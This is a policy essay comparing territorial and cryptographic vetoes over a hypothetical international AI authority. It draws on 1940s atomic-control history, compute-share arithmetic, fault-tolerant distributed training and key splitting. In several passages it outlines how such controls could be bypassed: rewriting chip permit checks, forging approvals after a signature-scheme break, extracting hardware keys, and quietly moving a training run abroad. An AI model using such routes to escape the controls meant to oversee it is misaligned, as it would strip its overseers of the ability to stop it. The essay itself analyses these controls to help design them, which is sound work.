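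Admiral Turner expected little trouble over where to put the main plants. He thought they would naturally go to the five permanent members (the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), which were the chief industrial as well as military powers. Eberstadt replied that poorer countries would press hard for plants because they wanted the electricity. Turner's approach would have created a balance among those five governments and left out all the others. The equivalent for AI would be to put the data centers where power and skilled staff are already plentiful, which is roughly what engineers would recommend.

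The plan failed because of a dispute over ownership. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), on 16 June, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko objected to an international agency that would own atomic plants, manage them and decide which countries could build others. He called the agency an "obedient tool" of American industrialists and financiers, and said the Soviet Union would never put any branch of its economy under foreign control. He also rejected any system of sanctions that was not subject to the Security Council veto. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy their stocks within three months. International inspectors would visit plants periodically and investigate suspected violations, but countries would keep their plants.

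Without international ownership, there were no international plants for a siting clause to distribute. Gromyko's objection also shows that a government may not regard hosting as a source of power. The consultants thought an Authority plant on Soviet soil would reassure Moscow, because Soviet troops could seize it if the system collapsed. But Gromyko saw such a plant as a piece of the Soviet economy run by foreigners, who he thought would answer to Washington. Some of this was propaganda, and Moscow had another reason to keep foreigners away because it was working on its own bomb. Still, a government asked to host a foreign-run data center today might have the same worry, especially if it trusted neither the authority's staff nor its own ability to stop them in time.

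The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and no Atomic Development Authority was ever created, so nobody has tried the strategic balance design. Its failure is weak evidence about the siting clause, because the talks broke down over things that would have had to come first.

### Where to keep a world police force

A parallel debate concerned where to keep weapons and troops, since an international body that punishes violators may need forces of its own and has to base them in some country. In 1944 James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the wartime bomb program, suggested putting an international arsenal in Canada. Canada was unlikely to misuse it, but the US Army was just across the border. In 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had helped draft the UN Charter, proposed five bases, which would have made it harder for any one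 government to capture the whole force.

In a paper approved on 23 January 1946 (date from Schnabel, 1996, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1945-1947*), the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a similar idea, a pool of atomic weapons under the Security Council, but could not see where to put it. The Council had no territory of its own that others could not violate. Countries would probably not agree to let one of them guard all the bombs. If several guarded them, the Joint Chiefs warned, each would have "ready-made surprise weapons".

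This was not an objection to the consultants' siting plan, which came later and dealt mainly with plants and raw material. The difference matters because the year of warning disappears if the host seizes finished bombs. One of Baruch's staff said at the August meeting that the warning period would be very short as long as bombs existed anywhere, and considerably longer if countries had destroyed them all. A data center with readable weights is more like a finished bomb than like a uranium plant, because whoever seizes it can use it immediately. The Joint Chiefs' warning may therefore apply better to an AI authority than the consultants' reassurance does, unless the locks hold.

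The officers and officials at that meeting did not find a better place for the bombs either. Kenney wanted the US to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Eberstadt doubted that other countries would accept this and thought that a UN force would need physical possession of any bombs that remained. He preferred that none remain. General Lemnitzer replied that if the international body had no bombs, a country would have more to gain by acquiring some and using them. In a letter to Baruch earlier that year, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had recommended relying on punishment. Under his plan, the Security Council would authorize atomic retaliation by majority vote, with no veto, and the near certainty of retaliation would deter violators. The location of the bombs would then have mattered less for deterrence, unless the violator was the country that held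 them.

In 1958 the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a detailed plan for a UN with its own standing army, which could have no bases in the twelve most populous states. A small country is less likely to overpower a force it hosts. Applied to the nine founders in Forethought's AI plan, the rule would exclude Japan, at present populations, and the US, where Forethought proposes to put half the compute. But the smaller hosts could still stop the machines, since Dutch police can close a data center about as easily as American police can. A small host also could not keep a stronger country from taking the site.

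In 1963, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested the opposite, stationing the international force inside the large industrial countries. The force would not have to invade to reach the factories where a major power might rearm, though it would be surrounded if the host turned against it. This makes more sense for soldiers than for data centers. Troops near an American weapons plant could at least try to occupy it, whereas a data center in Texas would give the authority no physical control over Texas, and the US could seize the data center.

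## How large a share of the compute gives a host a veto

A host that closes its data centers removes its share of the authority's compute. Whether this stops a task depends on the required share, q, which is the fraction of the authority's total compute that the task needs. If one or more hosts shut down a share s, the authority has 1 − s left, and it can no longer do the task if 1 − s is smaller than q. A group of hosts therefore has a physical veto over a task only if it can shut down a share larger than 1 − q, the authority's spare capacity.

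### Half in the US, half elsewhere

Forethought's plan would put half of the compute in the US and half in the other eight founding countries. It does not specify how the eight would divide their half, so suppose that each hosts 6.25% of the total. Suppose also that a task needs 60% of the compute, which leaves 40% spare. The US alone can stop the task because it hosts 50%. The other countries can stop it without the US only if at least seven of the eight act together, since six host 37.5% and seven host 43.75%.

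The smaller hosts have more power over tasks that use more of the machines:

| Required share (q) | Spare capacity | Can the US block alone? | Smaller hosts needed to block without the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | Yes | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | Yes | 2 |
| 0.8 | 20% | Yes | 4 |
| 0.6 | 40% | Yes | 7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | No | All 8 are too few |

One small host can block a task alone only if q, the share of the compute that the task needs, is above 0.9375. The figures would change if the compute were divided less evenly. If New Zealand hosted 1%, it could block only tasks that needed more than 99% of the compute. If Japan hosted the entire half outside the US, which the draft treaty would allow, it would have the same veto as the US.

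The plan's voting rules give small members more power to block decisions than their share of the compute does. Major decisions require the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four can block one by vote. Four small hosts would control 25% of the compute, so they could physically block a task only if it needed more than 75%.

Hosts can stop a defector by closing their sites only if the defector's remaining share of the compute is smaller than the share it needs. If the US broke the deal after creating AGI, which is the risk the plan is meant to address, it would already expect to lose the foreign half. All eight partners together could not stop it if its own half were enough for what it wanted to do. The US would also have chips outside the project. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),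 in *The Epoch Brief*. Protection against American defection would therefore have to come from the kill switches inside the American sites, which American officials could try to disable, and not from putting the other half of the machines abroad.

### Why the required share depends on the task

Closing a site usually slows training rather than preventing it, because the remaining chips can do the same arithmetic over a longer time. The share of compute the authority needs, q, therefore depends on its deadline. If the sites can share the work efficiently, q is the time the task would take at full capacity divided by the time available. For example, if a training run would take 60 days on all of the authority's compute and the authority can wait 100 days, it needs 60% of the compute.

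A host with a small share of the compute seems to have a weak veto. If a run would take 100 days at full capacity, losing 6.25% of the compute adds about a week, so the host has a veto only if the authority cannot accept that delay.

An authority would probably have the least spare compute during a record training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so an authority trying to stay ahead would plan to use nearly everything it had. But Forethought wants its project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. A project with that lead could absorb a delay of weeks or months. The closer it came to a monopoly, the less leverage a single small host would have from threatening delay, although a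 host that only wanted to slow the project down could still do so to some extent.

Routine use of a finished model is easier to move. The authority would run many independent copies and could send users to another country when a site closed. If the remaining sites were full, it could make people wait or drop the least important work. The required share then depends mostly on which work the authority is willing to delay or drop. It could be high if the authority had promised service to every member's hospitals and power companies, and low if most of the computing went to writing advertisements.

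Keeping one dangerous model running takes very little compute. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' worth of new AI chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. An authority with 1% of those chips could run at least a hundred thousand. A single copy needs enough chips to hold the model's weights in memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need 13 H100s, plus a few more for working space.

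The required share is then close to zero, and the spare capacity is close to 100%. To stop such a model, every host with enough chips and access to a copy would have to close its sites. If only eight of the nine did so, the model could keep running at the ninth. A single host's power to close its own sites is therefore worth least in the situation where members might most want an off-switch.

### Training one model in several countries

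The arithmetic so far depends on chips in different countries being interchangeable. They nearly are when running finished models. Training is harder to spread across countries because all the chips have to adjust the same set of weights. If the authority could train only inside one building, that building's host could stop a training run however small its share of the total compute, at least until the authority restarted the run elsewhere.

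The usual way to spread training over a distance is data parallelism, in which each site has a complete copy of the model. At every step, the sites take different parts of a batch of training data, and each calculates a gradient, which describes how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors on its part. The sites average their gradients, apply the same update to every copy and begin the next step. In the traditional version, every site waits for the slowest one at each step.

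Companies already split training runs between buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained models on about 100,000 GPUs spread over several buildings since Llama 4. Companies now want to spread training across regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart, because no single place can supply enough electricity for the largest runs.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* takes the idea much further with a hypothetical network of 23 data centers, each beside an American gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites, between Illinois and Georgia, would together draw 10 gigawatts. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring would connect them, and they would train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days.

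The run would need about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second per step for exchanging gradients, so even in the worst case the run would take only 5% longer than at a single site. Meeting that limit would require links of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer big single campuses as long as they can get the power, since a network adds engineering work, permits and places where things can break.

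An international authority would find this method harder to use. A ring linking Forethought's nine founders would be roughly 40,000 kilometers long. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so going around the ring would use up about 200 of the 250 milliseconds. Sending the gradients for so large a model in the remaining 50 would take more than a hundred cables like MAREA on every leg. The authority could accept a slower run, or train the model in two or three neighboring countries and use the other sites for something else. In that case, a host's share of the total compute would be a poor measure of its power over training.

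The other way out is to synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends out the changes in its weights since the last exchange. These changes are combined into one update, which is sent back to all the sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, found that such methods often cut synchronization by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet connections usable. By then, startups had trained models of about 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents. In one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The resulting models scored worse than others of similar size, though their makers were mainly trying to show that such training was possible.

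### A training run that tolerates missing sites

The original DiLoCo still has to wait for every site at each exchange. In April 2026, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model and its own part of the training data. A central program, the synchronizer, collects the learners' updates. The researchers split the model into 24 fragments and had the learners exchange one fragment at each step, in the background, while training continued.

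The synchronizer moves on once it has updates from a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. If there is time, it waits a little longer so that more learners can contribute. It gives absent learners a weight of zero. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a working learner before rejoining.

The purpose was to cope with broken hardware. The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one broke about every half minute. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work and never stopped entirely. A conventional system spent 58% of its time on useful work if it could drop broken chips and continue with the rest, and 27% if it could not. A model with 5 billion weights, trained under these simulated failures, averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for the conventional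 method, and 58.6 on image tests, against 59.4.

The researchers also trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight real learners spread across the US. Training ran about as fast as with all eight in one data center. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reported network speeds of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between the regions and a more than twentyfold gain over conventional synchronization. The technical paper qualifies that gain, calling the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged for faster links.

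If each of eight hosts ran one learner, seven could close their sites and the training would continue at about an eighth of the speed. The hosts could still have a veto if the training had to meet a deadline, but the software would not stop the run. This method makes it practical to spread training across countries, but it also makes each country less necessary, because the synchronizer treats a learner that a government has shut down the same way as one that has lost power through a fault.

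The evidence comes from small models. The largest in the quality comparisons had 9 billion weights, and none of the experiments deliberately and permanently removed an eighth of the machines. But the method compared better with conventional training as models grew. In a test close to what an authority would do after losing a host, the researchers started with four learners and added up to twelve more for parts of a run. The run took 62% as long, with about the same test scores, so an authority that could rent commercial chips might replace a departed host's learner without stopping training.

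A host could be harder to replace than its share of the compute suggests if it runs the synchronizer or holds private data. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and a host that shut it down would stop the sites from combining their work. But the authority could restart it in another country from a saved copy. Kryś and colleagues point out that distributed training might let countries contribute private data without sending it abroad. If a host's medical records never left its territory, closing its site would remove them from the training, but the rest of the run would continue.

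A charter could also require the synchronizer to wait for every host's learner, which would formally give each host a veto. But the software would implement that requirement as one number in its settings, and whoever ran the synchronizer could change it.

### Giving each country a different part of the model

An authority that wanted every host to have a veto could instead store a different part of the model in each country. Modern models consist of a long series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Engineers often put successive groups of layers on different chips, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. With nine hosts, each might hold a successive ninth of the layers, and the model would not work if any host were missing. General Cabell suggested a similar arrangement in 1946, in which several powers would each hold components of the same atomic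 bombs.

Putting different layers of a model at different sites, in a pipeline, can make engineering sense. Li and colleagues found that a pipeline needs more bandwidth than data parallelism and tolerates distance less well, because a delay between two groups of layers can hold up everything after them. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings for that reason. But many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many specialized parts and use only a few of them at a time. As the number of experts grows, data parallelism has to exchange more data, and a pipeline can become the better choice.

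Running the finished model would be slower. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers before the model can start on the next. On a 40,000-kilometer circuit, that takes at least a fifth of a second. The chips could stay busy by handling many people's requests in turn, but each person would get at most five tokens a second. For a problem that required 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the travel time alone would be nearly three hours. Choosing hosts close together would reduce the delay a lot, but the authority would lose some of the political spread it wanted.

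The design is also fragile. If each of nine sites works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all nine work at once only 91% of the time. A storm, a damaged cable or a drone strike at one site would stop the model everywhere, so any enemy that could hit a single host would also have a veto.

The authority could reduce that risk by keeping backups, and it would need some because a fire at one site would otherwise destroy a ninth of a model that might have cost billions of dollars. But copying a host's layers to another country weakens that host's veto. If two countries held each part, the model would stop only if both holders of the same part refused.

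The hosts lose their veto once anyone assembles a complete copy of the model, because its owner can run it in a single data center and continue training it there or across several sites with data parallelism. The parts are files, and at the speed of the 10-gigabit link considered earlier, a ninth of a trillion-weight model would take less than two minutes to copy. The authority could encrypt the parts and divide the keys among the members, but a host's power would then depend on the keys rather than on where the machines were. If a host destroyed its layers to prevent anyone from assembling a complete copy, the others might be able to retrain the missing part for much less than the cost of the whole model.

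### How quickly a veto wears off

A host's veto also weakens with time, because the authority can add compute elsewhere. After losing a share s, the authority has 1 − s of its old capacity. If that grows g-fold a year, then after t years it has (1 − s) × g^t. The authority is back to its old size when this equals 1, which gives

t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result depends heavily on g. In November 2026, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The higher number suits an authority that mainly runs models, and the lower one is probably a better guide for training.

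| Share lost | Time to replace it at 4.6-fold growth | Time to replace it at 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% (one small host) | 15 days | 25 days |
| 25% (four small hosts) | 2.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% (the US) | 5.5 months | 8.7 months |

The veto can end sooner, because the authority only needs to get back to q, the share of the original compute that the task requires. In the example where a task needs 60% of the compute, the US could block it by closing its half. If compute grew 4.6-fold a year, the other hosts would go from 50% to 60% of the original total in about six weeks.

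They would probably not manage that. The growth figure is for the whole world, and Epoch AI expects it to slow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A well-funded organization can beat the average, as OpenAI did when its computing power grew around fourfold in 2025. But new data centers add a lot of capacity at once, often after years of planning, so an authority could grow steadily at the global rate only if it had sites under construction or could rent chips from someone else.

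It would also matter which host had left. Most of the world's new AI chips go to the US, and American companies design most of them. If the US closed its half and then banned exports to its former partners, their capacity might hardly grow. Even if it grew 20% a year, they would need almost four years to replace the American half. If New Zealand closed its sites, the US could make up the difference with a small part of its ordinary growth. The Netherlands could slow that growth by withholding chipmaking machines, and South Korea could do so by withholding memory chips. In general, though, growth weakens the small hosts' vetoes faster than it weakens the American one.

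The formula also assumes a task of fixed size. If the authority is racing a rival and the frontier keeps advancing, it has to use more compute each year to keep its position. Losing half its machines would then leave it months behind even after it replaced them.

More efficient algorithms further shorten the time a veto on fixed tasks lasts, because they lower q even if no one builds new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from better chips, so multiplying it by the growth in capacity would count the chip improvements twice. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest site in 28 months would have 16 times the capacity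 of today's largest.

Suppose a task now needs 95% of the authority's compute, so any one of the nine hosts could block it. Suppose also that the amount needed falls by a factor of nine each year, the slowest of Epoch AI's rates. After about two days, no small host could block the task on its own. After three and a half months, the US could not block it either. After fifteen months, each small host would have enough chips to do the task by itself, and the other eight could not stop it by closing their sites.

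## Whether territory is harder to bypass than cryptographic keys

A host's veto weakens as the authority adds chips in other countries, but a key veto does not. If unlocking a model takes six of nine founders, it takes six however many data centers the authority owns. The usual reason to prefer territory anyway is that someone might break the keys. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A key veto works only while the mathematics behind the encryption, the hardware that enforces it and the software that asks for the key all hold.
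2. A host's control of its land depends on none of these.
3. The physical veto is therefore more robust.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because they count the ways a key veto can fail but leave out how likely each one is. Suppose the mathematics, hardware and software each have an independent 99% chance of surviving a given year. The chance that all three survive is about 97%. If a host has only a 95% chance of keeping control of its site that year, the key veto is safer, despite having three weak points. The argument needs evidence about how often each kind of control fails, and against whom.

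### Splitting a key

Forethought suggests splitting the key to the model weights using Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. Shamir's method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They use only the numbers 0 to 10 and count in a circle, as on a clock, so that 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. The dealer, meaning the person or program that splits the secret, picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each member one point on the line:

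- Member 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Member 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Member 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

If members 2 and 3 pool their shares, they see that the line rises by 3 from one member to the next. They can then find the secret by going back two steps from member 2's share, which gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 on this clock. Member 2 alone knows only that the secret plus twice the slope comes to 2. A slope of 1 would make the secret 0, and a slope of 6 would make it 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share rules nothing out, however fast member 2's computer is.

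For a threshold of six out of nine, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients. Any six founders can then recover the key. A real key would be one of about 10^77 possible numbers, and five shares would leave all of them equally likely, so no advance in mathematics or computing could help five founders work out the key from their shares alone.

### What the shares depend on

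The rest of the system has no such guarantee. Whoever splits the key has seen it and could keep a copy, though members can avoid this by generating the key jointly. A member can also submit a false share. If member 2 claimed to hold 3 instead of 2, members 1 and 2 would calculate a secret of 6, and the model would not open. With only two shares, nobody could tell who had lied.

In 1987, the computer scientist Paul Feldman published a way to catch such lies. The dealer publishes extra numbers, calculated from the secret and the slope, that everyone can use to check the shares. Calculating the secret from those numbers is extremely hard, but only because it requires solving the same kind of mathematical problem that protects much of today's internet traffic. Anyone who solved that problem could calculate the key without a single share. Later methods avoid publishing anything that gives the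 secret away, so the authority would have to choose its method carefully.

A thief who has a copy of the encrypted weights can also attack the encryption directly, without gathering the shares. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, is the obvious choice for encrypting such a large file. It scrambles data in repeated rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's models found a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. The paper also describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Neither result affected systems in use.

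The authority would also need digital signatures. A member signs an approval with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Chips can sign reports of what software they are running, so a distant government can check those reports. These signatures and the encrypted links between members use different mathematics from AES, and most of the recent problems have been with that mathematics.

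The largest gap appears after six founders have agreed to unlock the weights, because whoever controls the machine that unlocks them can keep the key or a readable copy, which members can no longer veto. The authority could keep the weights inside confidential computing hardware, but people with physical access to the chips can sometimes defeat it. It could also use chips that stop unless they receive a newly signed permit every day, which would let members change their minds, but the authority's engineers could redesign the software so that it no longer checks for a permit.

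The first premise is therefore true of a running model but too strong for a stored one. A backup that nobody has opened can be protected without special chips, as long as it has a sound cipher, a properly generated key and at least four founders who keep their shares secret.

### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Two American standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public line, and ML-DSA produces signatures.

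Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for some problems on these structured lattices. The computation it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected as n, one measure of the lattice's size, increases. Anthropic had given the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their panel published its conclusions the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack does not come close to breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Against the smallest versions of either, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, and vastly more than the best known attacks need. One reason is that both standards fix n at 256 and gain security by adding components.

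CIRG also noted that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. But the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the new attack soon, and did not know whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) agreed that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and told organizations to adopt them faster.

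An authority with a key veto could therefore keep using ML-KEM to deliver shares and ML-DSA to sign approvals. A practical version of the attack would threaten the deliveries, but not the shares themselves or weights encrypted with AES, since neither depends on lattices. Somebody who recorded six deliveries today could store the recordings until a better attack appeared, then rebuild the key and decrypt any copy of the weights they had stolen in the meantime.

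Each share is short enough to print on a card, so the authority could remove that risk at little expense by having the nine governments send diplomats to collect them. For approvals that have to travel electronically, it could follow CIRG's advice to combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and to design the system so that engineers can replace either one quickly.

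### The weaknesses nobody has published

More serious news came two days later, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. The agencies did not identify the systems. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

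*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms not based on lattices. He would not say which algorithms, or whether the threat involved quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

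Outside experts have tried to work out the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These curves, including the widely known P-256, protect a large share of the world's signatures and encrypted connections. He noticed that the NSA had told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones, but not for the older RSA system. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, found support for this in Google's plan for Chrome to stop trusting certain P-256 certificates while still accepting the equivalent RSA ones. He thinks P-256 is "probably bad" but doesn't know how bad.

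This is still inference. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the NSA's guidance does not call the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems. But if Valsorda is right, anyone able to carry out the attack could work out a founder's private key from its public one and sign as that founder. They could then forge an approval the founder had refused, issue permits to chips that members wanted to stop, or, if the kill switches accept signed commands, shut down a site in another member's name.

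The same attack would expose shares sent over links that relied on the weak curves, and the key itself if the authority had used Feldman's checking method on such a curve. It would not decrypt AES-encrypted weights or reveal shares that the members had collected in person.

Engineers can repair most software by changing the algorithm, though this can take months even for companies that knew about the problem early. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Hardware is harder to change. Trusted platform modules are small chips that store the keys proving a machine's identity, and Garrett notes that most of those more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and one size of RSA. *Cryptographic agility*, from Britain's NCSC, advises designing systems that can switch algorithms, because cryptography is now developing faster than people are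 used to. An authority that built its veto into chips would have to make sure that the chips could switch algorithms too.

Extracting a key from one of these modules may be cheaper than breaking the cryptography. Garrett guesses that it costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. That would give the attacker the identity of only one machine, but it would cost far less than a data center.

### Who would know that the keys had failed

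If everyone knows that the encryption has been broken, the members can replace the algorithm, and they should stop unlocking weights until they have. A break known to only one member is more serious, because the others could go on believing they had a veto for months after they had lost it.

In December 2026, knowledge of the new weaknesses was very uneven. The AI companies had told the US government, and Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Soghoian wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that, as he understood it, the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. He also cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at any findings. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered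 cryptography work* (2026), the agency is weighing sweeping restrictions on such research.

In Forethought's plan, the US is the member that the others most need protection from. It would also probably be the first to hear about a flaw in their keys. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany might have to guess from the wording of an advisory, as Valsorda did. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the new discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security", but the members of an AI authority would be worried about the sort of government that could use it.

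A key veto may also become less reliable as the models it is supposed to restrain improve. AI found the flaws in HAWK and the new attack on structured lattices, and both companies found the unpublished weaknesses while testing unreleased models. An authority set up to build the world's most capable AI would have even better tools for finding such flaws, and whoever controlled those tools could use them to attack the keys. That risk is the best evidence for the robustness argument, because a mathematical discovery would not help anyone keep the Dutch police out of a building in Rotterdam.

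### What territory depends on

The second premise is right about the act of stopping, since a technician can open a circuit breaker by hand even if every cipher has failed. But the host government also has to know when to do it. If its police cannot tell a forbidden training run from permitted work such as weather forecasting, it depends on software logs and signed reports from the chips, which can be forged if the signatures fail. It would then have to close the site on suspicion or leave it alone.

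Territory also has weaknesses, because whoever controls the ground can stop the machines, and that may not be the government that signed the treaty. An army faction could seize the data center on the first night of a coup attempt. If the power went off, as it did for the Americans at Incirlik, foreign partners might not know for hours which side had cut it or why.

An army that occupied a member state would gain the power to shut down the data center there. In May 1940 the Dutch government fled to London and remained the legal government of a country it no longer controlled. A government in that position today could take its share of the cryptographic key with it and keep voting on what the authority unlocked, but it would have to leave the data center behind.

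Members can cancel a stolen key share by issuing new ones, but they cannot reissue territory. If coup plotters found one member's share in a ministry safe, any six of the other eight members could rebuild the key and issue new shares to all eight. Once the eight destroyed their old shares, the stolen one would be useless, because it works only with five others from the same set.

### The strikes in the Gulf

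An outside attacker can strike a data center without a coup or an occupation. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes how Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers on 1 March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. The Guards later published a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Balents calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history.

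Iran stopped work at those sites in a dispute mainly with someone else. Neither host government had chosen this, and neither could have prevented it by refusing consent. If the sites had belonged to an AI authority with only a few percent of its compute to spare, Iran would have held a physical veto over the authority's largest tasks.

Data centers are hard to defend against physical attack. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defenses, but warns that all of them are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones. An attacker can also target the cooling equipment, transformers or generators, which are often easier to hit than the chips. Spreading the sites across member states limits how much one attack can destroy, but it also exposes the machines to each host's enemies.

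The strikes are weaker evidence about how long such a veto would last. To keep a large authority offline, an attacker would have to hit many sites and keep hitting them as engineers made repairs, whereas a host can keep its own site closed with a few guards.

### When a stronger state guards the site

A small host country might also be unable to enter a data center on its own territory. Brookings warns that if training clusters became concentrated abroad, the US might have to take on new commitments to defend them. American air defense crews and guards posted to protect a data center from drones could also keep the host's police out.

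In February 1964 Cuba cut off the water supply to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The US shipped water in, then built a desalination plant, and it still has the base. Cuba claims the land, but it would have to fight the US to close the base. A host country could end up in the same position if foreign troops guarded the data center on its land and the site had its own power plant. The host would have sovereignty over the site but not custody of it, so it would have no physical veto.

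A stronger state could also wait until the host acted and then retake the building. Most governments would hesitate to openly attack a partner over a delay of a few weeks, but they might hesitate less if they thought the model inside would permanently decide the balance of power. The host might deter an attack by threatening to destroy the chips before troops arrived, but only if the attacker could not do the same work elsewhere.

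### Comparing the two vetoes

| | Key veto | Physical veto |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Can cover one model or one decision, if each has its own key | Stops everything at the site |
| Speed | Immediate before anyone unlocks the weights; afterwards, only as fast as permits expire | Minutes once police are inside; days if the host only cuts grid power |
| Secrecy of a bypass | One member could break or copy a key without telling the others | Troops at the gate are obvious; work moving abroad may not be |
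| When it fails | Every member may lose its veto at once | Usually one host loses its veto |

Keys are better suited than territory to ordinary disagreements. Four founders who opposed releasing one model could withhold their shares of its key while the authority's other models kept serving hospitals. A host with the same objection would have to switch off the hospitals' model too if it ran in the same building. This advantage is limited, because a key that unlocks weights for a safety test also unlocks them for any other use unless the hardware restricts their use.

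Electronic controls can also be blunt if nobody has built more precise ones. In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, which briefly took the models offline for everyone worldwide, according to Balents.

A government must act to use the physical veto but not the cryptographic one, so indecision also has different effects. A model stays locked while a founder's cabinet argues over whether to unlock it, but a site stays open until its host decides to close it.

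A host has one crude way to notice that the authority has moved a training run abroad. If the move left the local chips idle, the site's electricity use would drop, and the local grid company could see this on the meter. But the authority could hide the move by giving the chips other work, and the host might then guard the site for months without realizing it had lost its veto.

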